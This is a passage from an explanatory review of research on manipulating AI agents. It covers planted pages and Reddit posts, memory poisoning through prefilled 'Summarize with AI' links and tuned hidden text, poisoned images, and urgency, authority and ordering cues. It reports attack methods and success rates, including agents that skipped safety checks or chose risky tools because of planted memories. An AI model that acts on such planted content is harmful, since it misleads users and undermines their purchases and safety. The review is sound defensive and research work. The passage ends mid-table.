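All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack any commercial deep-research system, because that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web. Instead, they counted the sources such systems cite. User-generated content accounted for 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%) in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 (0.4%) in those from OpenAI's system. These shares are an imperfect measure of exposure, because a system may read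 pages that it doesn't cite. Still, a planted Reddit comment seems far less likely to reach a user through OpenAI's system than through Google's.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 newer models. They asked 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the ten search results with invented pages promoting a particular brand. In the terms above, they fixed exposure in advance and measured only what happened after it. Their standard was also stricter than a mention, because the answer had to recommend the brand.

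The attack success rate averaged 13.4%. It ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4 mini at 0.8%. The rate also depended heavily on what the attacker planted.

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
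| One page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three different sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions, the main method of attack against Bing in 2024, had almost stopped working. False evidence hidden in the same places worked better, and visible pages that seemed to confirm one another worked best. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two agreeing sources and 77% with three. Neither repeating the same source three times nor changing its position in the results made a difference. The model apparently treated three pages by one author as three independent sources.

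The overall rates leave out some of the attackers' influence. When the three sources cited one another and the model didn't recommend the brand, its answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15.0% of cases.

The two most resistant models got their low scores in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4 mini searched little and seems to have relied on what it had learned in training, which can't help with something new. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a recent open-source agent, and planted three pages praising an add-on they had invented. GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. Claude rejected it every time, but without any attack it had also dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases,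 although they are real, so suspicion that strong also keeps users from getting good recommendations.

These tests used fixed texts. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) develops an attack that keeps varying and recombining its strategies, which may be harder to resist.

### How a planted page ends a search

A research agent could protect itself by searching further when it finds a surprising claim. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tests whether agents do this, using two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. "Well poisoning" here means publishing false but authoritative-sounding documents for agents to find. The researchers took 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts that take several searches to find, and wrote documents supporting a wrong answer to each.

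When researchers inserted such a document directly into the search results, the agent gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time. It also ran fewer searches than usual and reported more confidence. According to Salesforce, the agent switched from looking for an answer to confirming the one it had found, and gave that answer even when it found no support for it.

In a more realistic test, the agent had to find the documents itself among more than 100,000 genuine ones. With one planted document per question, the larger model gave the attacker's answer in 22.9% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If it accepted planted documents about 80% of the time here too, it found them for roughly 29% of the questions. Less specific documents, each supporting only one of the facts in a question, succeeded in 18.5% of cases.

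Planted answers are hard to resist on BrowseComp, because the larger model answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly even without an attack. The planted answers were also mistakes that other models had made on the same questions, so the models were probably more likely to accept them than arbitrary falsehoods. A shopper's question usually has better-known answers, and an agent has more chances to come across them.

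### Attempts on Reddit

Public comments can end up in AI answers without any attack. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old joke from Reddit. Companies now try to get the same effect on purpose. In late May 2026, the moderators of the Reddit forum r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The forum has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported the moderators' explanation that "companies are using us for AEO" (AI-engine optimisation, another name for generative engine optimisation).

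A moderator later gave an example, which appears in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. An apparently ordinary user asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After other accounts had replied, the user added a link to the app, "since people keep asking". The moderator deleted the thread and believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

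These reports are good evidence that companies are trying to influence AI answers, but not that they succeed. Nobody has measured how many answers the posts changed, and the link in that thread could also have been meant for human readers. Reddit told 404 Media that it has sophisticated systems to detect coordinated manipulation and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove a human is behind them.

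Such checks can catch bots more easily than they can catch a single sentence posted by a real person. Tingwei Zhang, one of the researchers behind the deep-research experiments, told 404 Media that a planted comment is hard to tell from a genuine one. People recommend restaurants to each other, and a moderator can't reasonably forbid that just because a language model might read the comment.

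## Planted memories in AI assistants

A comment planted on a web page affects an answer only if the agent retrieves that page. An attacker can avoid this dependence by getting the text into an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The assistant's software then adds the false information to later prompts without further action by the attacker. Unlike fake ratings and reviews, which misdescribe the options, a planted memory can misdescribe the user, for instance by recording a brand preference the user never expressed.

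### How an assistant writes and recalls memories

Assistants keep facts about the user in a dedicated store, draw on the text of earlier conversations, or do both. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of writing to the store. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model saves an entry by calling a memory tool. In other systems, a separate program such as Mem0 reads the conversation and selects what to save.

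Recall also varies. ChatGPT puts every saved memory into the prompt, while Mem0 searches for the entries closest in meaning to the new question. A third method has a second model choose the relevant entries. Pulipaka and colleagues summarise the whole process in two lines:

*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

*M* is the memory before the conversation, and *U* is the user's input, including any attached document or web page. *W* selects what to add to *M*, producing the new memory *M*′. In a later conversation with input *U*′, *R* recalls entries from *M*′ and *G* generates the answer *y*. The attacker controls only the attached document in *U*. That document is not in *U*′, so it can affect *y* only through *M*′.

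### Why one insertion affects many answers

For the attack to work, the assistant has to write the false memory, recall it later and use it:

Pr[biased answer] = Pr[written] × Pr[recalled | written] × Pr[used | recalled]

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately. They hid text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. The table covers attempts to plant false preferences, beliefs and similar traits when the model itself handled saving. New conversations on a related subject followed, and a second model chose which memories to recall.

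| Model | Written | Recalled | Used once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

For GPT-5.5, the three rates multiply to about 50%. The attacker has to succeed at the first stage only once. If the entry stays in memory and the other two rates hold, about five of the next ten conversations on the subject would be biased, even if they took place weeks apart.

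When the new conversation was about an unrelated subject, though, the second model recalled the false memory in only 3% to 8% of cases, and the assistant used it in at most 6% of the conversations where the prompt included it. A false preference for a brand of drink would therefore affect shopping for drinks but little else.

The rates at which the models saved the false memory also depend on a carefully tuned text. One model proposed wordings and another criticised the failures until the text worked across many documents. A simpler attack, a fake user review containing the same false memory, worked less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models and never on Claude, but 62% to 79% of the time on the other three. When a separate program saved the memories, the tuned text's success rate fell for every model, to 13.6% for Claude and 75.0% for GPT-5.5.

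Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22. The attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that the products were vulnerable but not how often a new attack would work.

### Microsoft's investigation

Companies had already begun trying to plant memories. In February 2026, Microsoft described a practice it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request. In the cases Microsoft found, the request contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company, usually as a trusted source.

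The request is contained in the link, and the assistant receives it as if the visitor had typed it. A safeguard that treats only outside content, such as web pages and emails, as untrusted would therefore not apply to it.

In a 60-day review of AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, and the most aggressive were written to save whole passages of marketing copy to the assistant's memory. Some accounts confuse the number of prompts with the number of companies. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, gives the number of companies as over 50.

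Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO is search engine optimisation). One is CiteMET, a code package for adding the buttons to a website. An earlier version of Microsoft's post also named AI Share URL Creator, a web page that generates the links.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the message or whether any later recommendation changed. In a demonstration with a fictional website, clicking the button did add the site to an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. The post's main example of harm, a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on a biased recommendation, is hypothetical. Microsoft also says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time.

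### Memories that redirect an agent's choice of tools

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stored preference could change which tools an agent uses. They ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two common frameworks for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, with 36 real tools in each. They paired every tool with a copy that did the same job but carried a "risky" label, and told the agent to prefer the safe version by default.

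The researchers then stored a preference for the risky copy, cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task. It chose the risky copy in 97.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and framework. It never did so when its memory was empty or contained a preference for the safe tool. In a separate test, a stored preference for a faster workflow made agents skip or reorder safety steps, such as a risk check before a payment, in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. A general preference for risky tools carried over to different kinds of task almost every time. A stored preference still worked after more than 30 rounds of conversation.

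These high rates are less surprising because the planted preference arrived as a user's message openly asking the agent to save it, and the agent's instructions were to follow the user's stored preferences. The experiment shows that agents follow preferences already in their memory, but it doesn't show that an outsider can easily put them there. It is still a fair model of Microsoft's buttons, which also deliver their text as the user's own request.

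When the researchers had a program summarise each conversation before saving it, the preference reached memory in only 61% to 64% of trials, but the agent followed the preference in all of those trials. Adding 100 harmless entries to the memory lowered the success rate only slightly, to between 91.7% and 100%.

Even after the user asked for the safe tools, agents went back to the risky ones on later tasks in every trial, because the stored entry was still in memory.

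### Poisoned images

A planted memory can be an image. In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) studied shopping assistants that save users' photos, such as a picture of a living room, and consult them for later recommendations. The assistant finds relevant photos the way a retriever finds texts, by comparing lists of numbers. The attacker changes a photo's pixels slightly, so that it looks the same to a person but its numbers move towards a product category the attacker wants to promote. The altered photo could reach other people's assistants through a platform where users share pictures.

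Qian ran 1,000 simulated sessions of shopping, interior design and travel planning, using Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and GPT-4V. The final recommendation matched the attacker's goal in 85.1% of cases. Some of those products might have suited the user anyway, so Qian defines a memory's influence by comparing recommendations with and without it:

Δ(*m*) = E_Q[**1**[*G* ∈ Agent(*Q*, *M*)] − **1**[*G* ∈ Agent(*Q*, *M* ∖ {*m*})]]

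*G* is the attacker's goal, *Q* is a later request, and *M* ∖ {*m*} is the memory with the photo *m* removed. As before, **1**[…] is 1 when the statement inside is true, and E_Q is the average over later requests. After checks based on this comparison, Qian attributed a successful recommendation to the photo in 82.3% of cases. The rate fell to 68.8% when the assistant converted images with a program the attacker had not prepared for.

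Qian's own defence cleans each photo before saving it and checks how much each retrieved memory changes the recommendation. It cut the rate to 8.3%, and to 24.7% against an attacker who knew how it worked. The simulated users followed scripts and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current shopping services.

### How long the effect lasts

The effect of a planted memory can fade as an assistant saves more entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems. The researchers added one malicious text to a tool's output in the first of a series of sessions, then gave the agent ordinary tasks. Some runs used a plain text, and others used one that a second model had tuned to the memory system.

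| Memory system | Later tasks affected, plain text | Later tasks affected, tuned text | Runs affected at least once, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti stored the text almost every time but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks, because its searches return short facts rather than whole records. Leaving out most of a record can therefore protect a user by accident.

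In longer series of up to 60 sessions that mixed four kinds of work, the effect weakened over time in every system except Letta. Letta includes a core set of memories in every prompt, and the planted text continued to affect about 15% of its tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found a similar difference between two agents. Hermes, which loads its saved memory at the start of each session, was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw, which retrieves memories only when the model triggers a search.

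When the memory already held about 48 conversations, the planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. Even so, 45.2% of runs with Memora were affected at least once. *MemPoison* (2026) similarly found that increasing the number of stored records from 50 to 500 lowered the corruption rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, but the rate was still 39% to 44%. A new user with few stored memories is probably an easier target than a long-standing user.

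### Why a planted preference looks real

Most genuine memories also appear without the user asking for them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request. Microsoft advises people to delete suspicious memories that they don't remember creating, but many genuine memories would look suspicious by that test too.

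The wording of a memory reveals little about whether it was planted. "Prefers Brand X" reads the same whether the user once mentioned liking the brand or a document planted the claim. An assistant asked to explain a recommendation may cite the memory, but that does not establish where the memory came from. Removing the entry to see whether the recommendation changes does not establish this either, because removing a genuine preference should also change the recommendation.

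Provenance, a reliable record of who produced a piece of data, would show when a supposed user preference came from a web page. It helps less when the user unknowingly delivered the attack. A click on one of the buttons creates a request from the user's own account, and a poisoned photo may be the user's own upload. In Qian's tests, checking provenance lowered the attack's success rate only from 82.3% to 79.8%. Checking the entries themselves worked better in another setting, where Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORY Wins All*, detected 82.1% of planted opinions with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

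### What users can inspect and delete

ChatGPT users can review, change and delete their saved memories. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists saved memories under its personalisation settings, where users can remove single entries or turn the feature off. However, these lists may be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, using invented people with unusual personal details. On average, the memories visible to the user contained about 20% fewer of those details than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five assistants still revealed some details. The study didn't plant commercial preferences, but a user could miss a planted preference in the same way.

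If an agent acts on a false memory and saves a record of what it did, that record may repeat the attacker's instruction. With the tuned text in A-MEM, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted material retrieved at least one such record, according to Yang and colleagues' figures. Deleting only the original by then would have left a copy behind. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) found that even after an experimental memory system had removed an exchange's own records, a test could still distinguish the resulting memory from one that had never stored the exchange. Clearing the whole memory is safer than deleting one entry, but it also erases the user's genuine preferences.

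Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot, including filters for known attacks and better separation of the user's instructions from outside content. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It gave no success rates from before and after the changes. In the audit a few months later, Jarin and colleagues found that pasted text containing cues such as "remember" still led Copilot to save 25% more personal details, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. They tested pasted text rather than buttons, so this doesn't contradict Microsoft's account.

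Vendors may be able to reduce the risk without training a new model. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when its documents and memory tools were arranged as they are for Claude or Gemini, rather than in its usual ChatGPT style.

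## Urgency cues, popularity claims, ordering and one-sided evidence

A shop can steer an AI agent even when every price and specification is correct. It can put a countdown beside one product, call another a best seller, or list the products it most wants to sell at the top of the page. Fake ratings and planted memories, by contrast, corrupt the information the agent works from.

### Countdown timers and low-stock warnings

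A cue is a short signal, such as "only a few left" or "best seller", that shifts a choice. Shopping sites use urgency cues to make people decide quickly and compare less. These cues are a type of dark pattern, an interface design meant to steer people into things they did not intend to do.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested AI agents on 700 web tasks that each contained a dark pattern, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. They also had 200 people attempt tasks from both sets. On the generated sites, urgency cues led agents to do what the designer wanted in 50.0% to 87.5% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 22.7% for people.

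Two newer benchmarks found almost no effect. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) gave 17 open models booking tasks in which the user wanted the cheapest option that met a stated requirement. Adding a low-stock banner and a countdown to a more expensive option raised its share of bookings from 11% to 14%. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated shop. The model bought the best product in all 60 attempts without cues, and in 59 of 60 when scarcity and popularity cues promoted other products.

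The difference is most likely due to how precisely each request defines the best option. In one DECEPTICON task, the agent is told to find "the best Air Fryer" with no definition of "best", so it has to find some basis for choosing and can use the cue. The other two benchmarks define the best option exactly. Cuvin and colleagues also tested older models, which may explain part of the difference.

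### Why a program responds to time pressure

A countdown timer harms people's decisions partly by leaving them less time to compare options. An AI agent can usually read all the listings long before the timer runs out, so the timer must affect it in some other way.

One possibility is that the cue carries information. Low stock suggests that other customers wanted the product, which a shopper who knows nothing else might reasonably consider. In the air-fryer task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy Air Fryer B before it disappeared forever. When Cuvin and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to 256 tokens of reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose a different model. With 16,000 tokens, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the message "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product" and chose Air Fryer B. The agent was not rushed into this choice, since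 it had more room to reason than in the first case.

Models may also have learned human habits from text that people wrote. Psychologists often trace human biases to limited attention and memory, but agents show similar biases without having the same limits. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore suspect that agents' biases come from the training data and the rewards used in training.

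The two explanations make different predictions about a cue that contains no extra information. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and an equivalent product with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both sentences give the same return rate. At equal prices, GPT-4o recommended the first product in 72% of trials, which information alone cannot explain.

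GPT-4o also responded to what a cue meant. A recommendation from "audio experts" strongly affected its choice of headphones but had almost no effect on its choice of coffee machine. Both explanations therefore seem to apply to this model. They remain hard to separate for scarcity, because Buecheler and colleagues tested only one scarcity sentence and no paraphrase of it.

### Authority and popularity claims

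Cherep and colleagues compared agents with people on a wider range of cues, using software called ABxLab. An agent received two product pages in separate browser tabs and had to put the better product in its basket. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and had ten short sentences to add to one page or the other. One sentence called the product a best seller, and another said that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made it a top pick. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. Thirty people made 1,500 choices between the same pairs.

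Adding a sentence made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose the product. The effect was three to four times as large for GPT-4o (30.7 points), Gemini 2.5 Pro (31.2) and Claude Sonnet 4 (37.2). But it was smaller for nine of the 17 models than for people, including o3 (7.7) and GPT-5 mini (8.8). Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but that conclusion does not hold for these sentences alone.

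Much of the overall gap comes from star ratings. A higher rating made GPT-5 61.8 points more likely to choose a product. For people, the increase was only 5 points, which chance could explain. Preferring the better-rated product is not a mistake in itself, but this greater sensitivity means fake ratings could influence an agent more than a person.

The sentences had much larger effects when the researchers gave both products the same rating and price. GPT-5's response rose from 13.4 points to 53.3, and GPT-4o's from 30.7 to 62.1. People did not take this version of the test, so there is no human comparison. The figures also exaggerate the harm, because a user loses little when a cue decides between two equally good products.

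The Wirecutter sentence had the largest average effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller claim. In a further test with six models, the authority cues had almost no effect when the researchers told the agent that its user did not trust expert recommendations. When they told it that the user valued expert opinion, it followed those cues almost every time. An explicit preference seems to determine whether the agent follows a cue, so a user can protect against a cue only by anticipating it.

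### How much extra an agent will pay

Buecheler and colleagues developed price-equivalent auditing to measure how much worse an option an agent would accept because of a cue. They attach the cue to one of two otherwise identical products, then raise that product's price until the model recommends it only half the time. Counting how often the agent chooses a cued product over an identical one does not measure this.

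Let *S*(*g*) be the share of trials in which the model recommends the cued product when it costs a fraction *g* more than the other. The price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which this share falls to one half:

PE = min{*g* : *S*(*g*) ≤ 1/2}

The researchers test eight premiums from 0 to 26% and draw a straight line between the two results on either side of one half. Suppose, for instance, that a model recommends the cued product in 62% of trials at a premium of 8% and in 41% at 12%. The crossing point is then

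8% + (62 − 50)/(62 − 41) × (12% − 8%) ≈ 10.3%

The model would be equally likely to recommend either pair of headphones if the plain pair cost $100 and the cued pair cost about $110.30. A buyer who followed a recommendation for the cued pair would then pay about $10.30 more because of one added sentence. The price-equivalent measures in dollars how much a cue inflates an option's apparent worth.

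Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. Each product in a pair carried the cue equally often, and the cued product came first in half the trials. The table gives the price-equivalents for GPT-4o, the only text-generating model that received the full set of cues.

| Added sentence | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
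| Neutral factual sentence | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| "A popular choice" | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts in that product | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | 22.3% | over 26% |

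For headphones, six of the conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so the usual equal-price test would have rated them about equally strong, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. That test can even rank cues in the wrong order. The scarcity sentence won 95% of choices in it and the "9 out of 10" sentence won only 72%, but the "9 out of 10" sentence had a price-equivalent about fourteen times as large.

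Scarcity claims such as "only a few left" had little effect beyond breaking the tie between identical products, which any extra text can do. For every model whose results the researchers could interpret, the claim offset a price difference of at most 2%. With GPT-4o, it offset no more than a neutral sentence did. Claude Sonnet avoided the product labelled scarce, recommending it in only 19% of trials when prices were equal.

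The price-equivalents of other cues varied widely between models. An expert recommendation was equivalent to a 19.8% price difference for GPT-4o, 14.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. These differences partly reflect each model's sensitivity to price. Amazon's Nova Micro still recommended a best seller at more than double the price of an otherwise identical product, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10% and neither had a cue, so its high price-equivalent mostly reflects insensitivity to price.

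In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) also expressed the effect of an authority cue as an equivalent price discount. According to Buecheler and colleagues, Chu and Hou varied the cue and the price in separate experiments, so the model never had to weigh one against the other.

Price-equivalents are more reliable for ranking cues than for giving exact amounts. For the 10,000-customer claim, they ranged from 10.0% to more than 26% across individual pairs of headphones. Rephrasing the task changed the values of strong cues by up to 8 points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the values for a current model could be quite different.

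### Whether stronger models resist better

Cuvin and colleagues ran four models in the same basic agent program. Across all types, dark patterns on the generated sites steered these agents in 70.8% to 78.5% of attempts and people in 31.0%. Two ready-made agents were steered somewhat less often, in 59.6% and 68.3% of attempts. Popularity claims produced one of the widest gaps, with rates of 60.0% to 94.1% for agents and 17.7% for people.

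Larger models followed the dark pattern more often. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, did so in 38.5% of attempts at its smallest size (3 billion parameters) and 73.7% at its largest (72 billion). Raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens increased its rate from 37.6% to 71.2%, but extra reasoning made no clear difference to o3. In the tests with false log entries, by contrast, the stronger of two models resisted better.

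Part of the increase may come from small models getting stuck, since an agent that cannot use an online shop cannot buy the wrong product either. The smallest Qwen model completed the user's task in 11.7% of attempts and followed the dark pattern in 38.5%, so at least about half of its attempts ended with neither. The largest completed the task in 38.6% of attempts, more than three times the smallest model's rate, while the rate of following dark patterns slightly less than doubled. Gemini's results fit the researchers' explanation better. Its success rate rose from 16.4% to 26.9%, more slowly than its susceptibility, and the air-fryer example shows how longer reasoning can give a cue more weight.

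Tests on 2026 models suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues built nine simulated marketplaces where they could switch on eight ways of steering customers, including sponsored listings, urgency cues and late extra charges. With all eight switched on in the general shop, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of attempts at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% to about 50%. At low effort, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra bought it in 11.7% of attempts, and Luna, which is smaller still, never did.

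On this measure, by contrast, weakness can make a model look easier to steer than it is. A model that cannot find the best product gets the same score as one that the shop steered away from it, so the small models' low scores could reflect either problem. Sol found the best product every time when the steering was off, even at low effort, so its improvement must have come from more reasoning helping it resist the steering.

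Liu likewise found that larger models in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families served their users better, and noted the contrast with DECEPTICON. But Liu's measure of success also covers privacy, consent and honest reporting, so the result is only indirect evidence about cues. The models in DECEPTICON date from 2024 and 2025, and its finding that more capable models are more susceptible may no longer hold for the strongest models.

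### Position on the page

An agent's choice can depend on order even when the order means nothing. GPT-4o recommended the first product in 56.3% of Buecheler and colleagues' trials, and in about 65% when the cues were weak. Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 97%. A test that puts the cued product first half the time would give Llama a score close to 50%, which could be mistaken for indifference even though the model almost always chooses the first product.

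The researchers estimated the price equivalent of the first position, as they did for cues. It was worth at most 3.2% for the price-sensitive models, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B. Sellers write their product descriptions, but the platform decides the order and could sell the first position.

The direction of order bias depends on how the agent receives the options. In ABxLab, where agents opened product pages one after another, most models favoured the page they viewed second when ratings and prices were equal, though GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first. GPT-4o was 39.5 percentage points less likely to choose the product it had viewed first, but it leaned towards the first product when Buecheler and colleagues put both descriptions in one prompt.

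Order matters more in a real shop because it can keep the best product from being considered. On average, the five models in Li and colleagues' main test bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts without steering and 17.3% with all eight steering methods. The shops gave no false information, and the agent could find every price and specification before paying. The researchers also tried each method alone on GPT-5.6 Sol (at low reasoning effort), which had a perfect score without steering.

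| Method | What the shop does | Fall in best purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored placement | Puts promoted products near the top, labelled as sponsored | 36.7 points |
| Preferential ranking | Lists its preferred products first | 25.0 |
| Drip pricing | Shows the full price only on the product page | 16.7 |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselects extras or upgrades | 10.0 |
| Promotional framing | Adds discount labels and comparison prices | 6.7 |
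| Friction | Adds steps to reach other products | 5.0 |
| Trust signals | Gives badges and reviews more prominence | 3.3 |
| Scarcity and popularity | Shows low-stock and high-demand messages | 1.7 |

With 60 attempts per method, the smallest differences amount to only one or two purchases. The large differences come from controlling what the agent sees first and when it learns the price. Using all eight methods together caused a fall of 48.3 points, not much more than sponsored placement alone, apparently because most of them exploit the same weaknesses.

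To see how placement works, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. When the product was in its normal position, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they opened the page in all 60 and bought the product in 48. Being easier to find accounts for only a small part of the increase in purchases, and agents also treated the product more favourably because of where it appeared.

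They also stopped searching too soon. In a larger version of the shop, each search returned 2,112 products over 88 pages, and the best one was never on the first page. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found it in 90.0% of attempts without steering. With steering, it failed in all 50 attempts, each time buying an acceptable product from the first page. The shop had filled that page with the products it preferred, so the page was not the fair sample that would have made it sensible to stop after a few good options. When the researchers gave the agent a fixed record of the user's request and a tool for checking whether it had searched enough, it succeeded in 80.0% of attempts.

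Even the order of words in the user's request affected what agents bought. When a request asked for a laptop that was both light and long-lasting, without prioritizing either quality, agents bought the inspected product that did best on the first-mentioned quality in 45 of 50 attempts. When the researchers reversed the order, agents switched to the other quality in 41 of 50.

Liu found that moving a more expensive option to the top and labelling it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you" barely changed its share of bookings, which rose from 11% to 12%. The agents had little searching to do, because they received only six options, with all the prices in one list, and were told to take the cheapest suitable one. Liu mentions these features as possible reasons for the small effect but did not vary them.

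Li and colleagues chose the favoured products at random but always excluded the best one, so these figures cover only cases where the shop's interests conflict with the user's. The figures don't measure how often such conflicts occur. A real shop will sometimes promote the product that is best for the user, and steering then does no harm.

### Pages shown only to AI visitors

A website can also show AI agents a different page from the one people see. If it detects that a visitor is an agent, it can add a popularity claim or reorder the products for that visitor alone. A user who opens the same address to check the agent's recommendation would then see the page without those changes.

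ABxLab similarly intercepts each page and changes it before the agent receives it, as Cherep and colleagues explain on the project's website. It can do this on existing websites without their owners' involvement. The large effects in those experiments therefore came from edits that no human visitor to the site would have seen.

This is evidence of how agents would respond to such pages, not of how many sites serve them. A website would also have to identify agents reliably. The researchers did not need to do this because they controlled the agent's connection. Agents that use an ordinary browser on the user's own computer may be harder to identify.

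### One-sided sets of ordinary documents

A search engine or recommendation system can also influence an agent by choosing which documents the agent reads. Each document may be relevant and honest, so a filter has no single text to remove. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) measured this effect using 100 short posts about remote work. A language model wrote the posts, which ranged from strongly favouring office work to strongly favouring remote work and contained no instructions.

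Usman gave an agent a set of posts favouring one side, and in separate runs a mirrored set favouring the other, with the same mix of strong and mild opinions and of calm and heated language. The agent then made six decisions for a company, each with an office-based option (scored 0), a mixed option (1) and a remote option (2). For each decision, the effect of the selection is the average difference

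Δ = mean(*Y*_office − *Y*_remote)

where *Y*_office is the score after reading the pro-office posts and *Y*_remote the score after the pro-remote ones. A negative Δ means the decision followed the evidence, and −1 means that it moved by one full option.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, chose a remote-first policy in all 50 trials after reading a balanced set of posts. When 40 of the 50 posts favoured the office and the other ten were neutral, it chose a mixed policy in 34 of 50 trials (Δ = −0.68). Changing the order of a balanced set of posts had no clear effect. A version of Gemma 4 chose the mixed policy in all 300 trials, regardless of the posts it was given.

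Usman then tested whether five posts could predict the effect of 45 others. The table shows the effect of those 45 posts on three open models that were not used to design the test.

| Decision | LFM2.5 | Granite 4 | Apertus |
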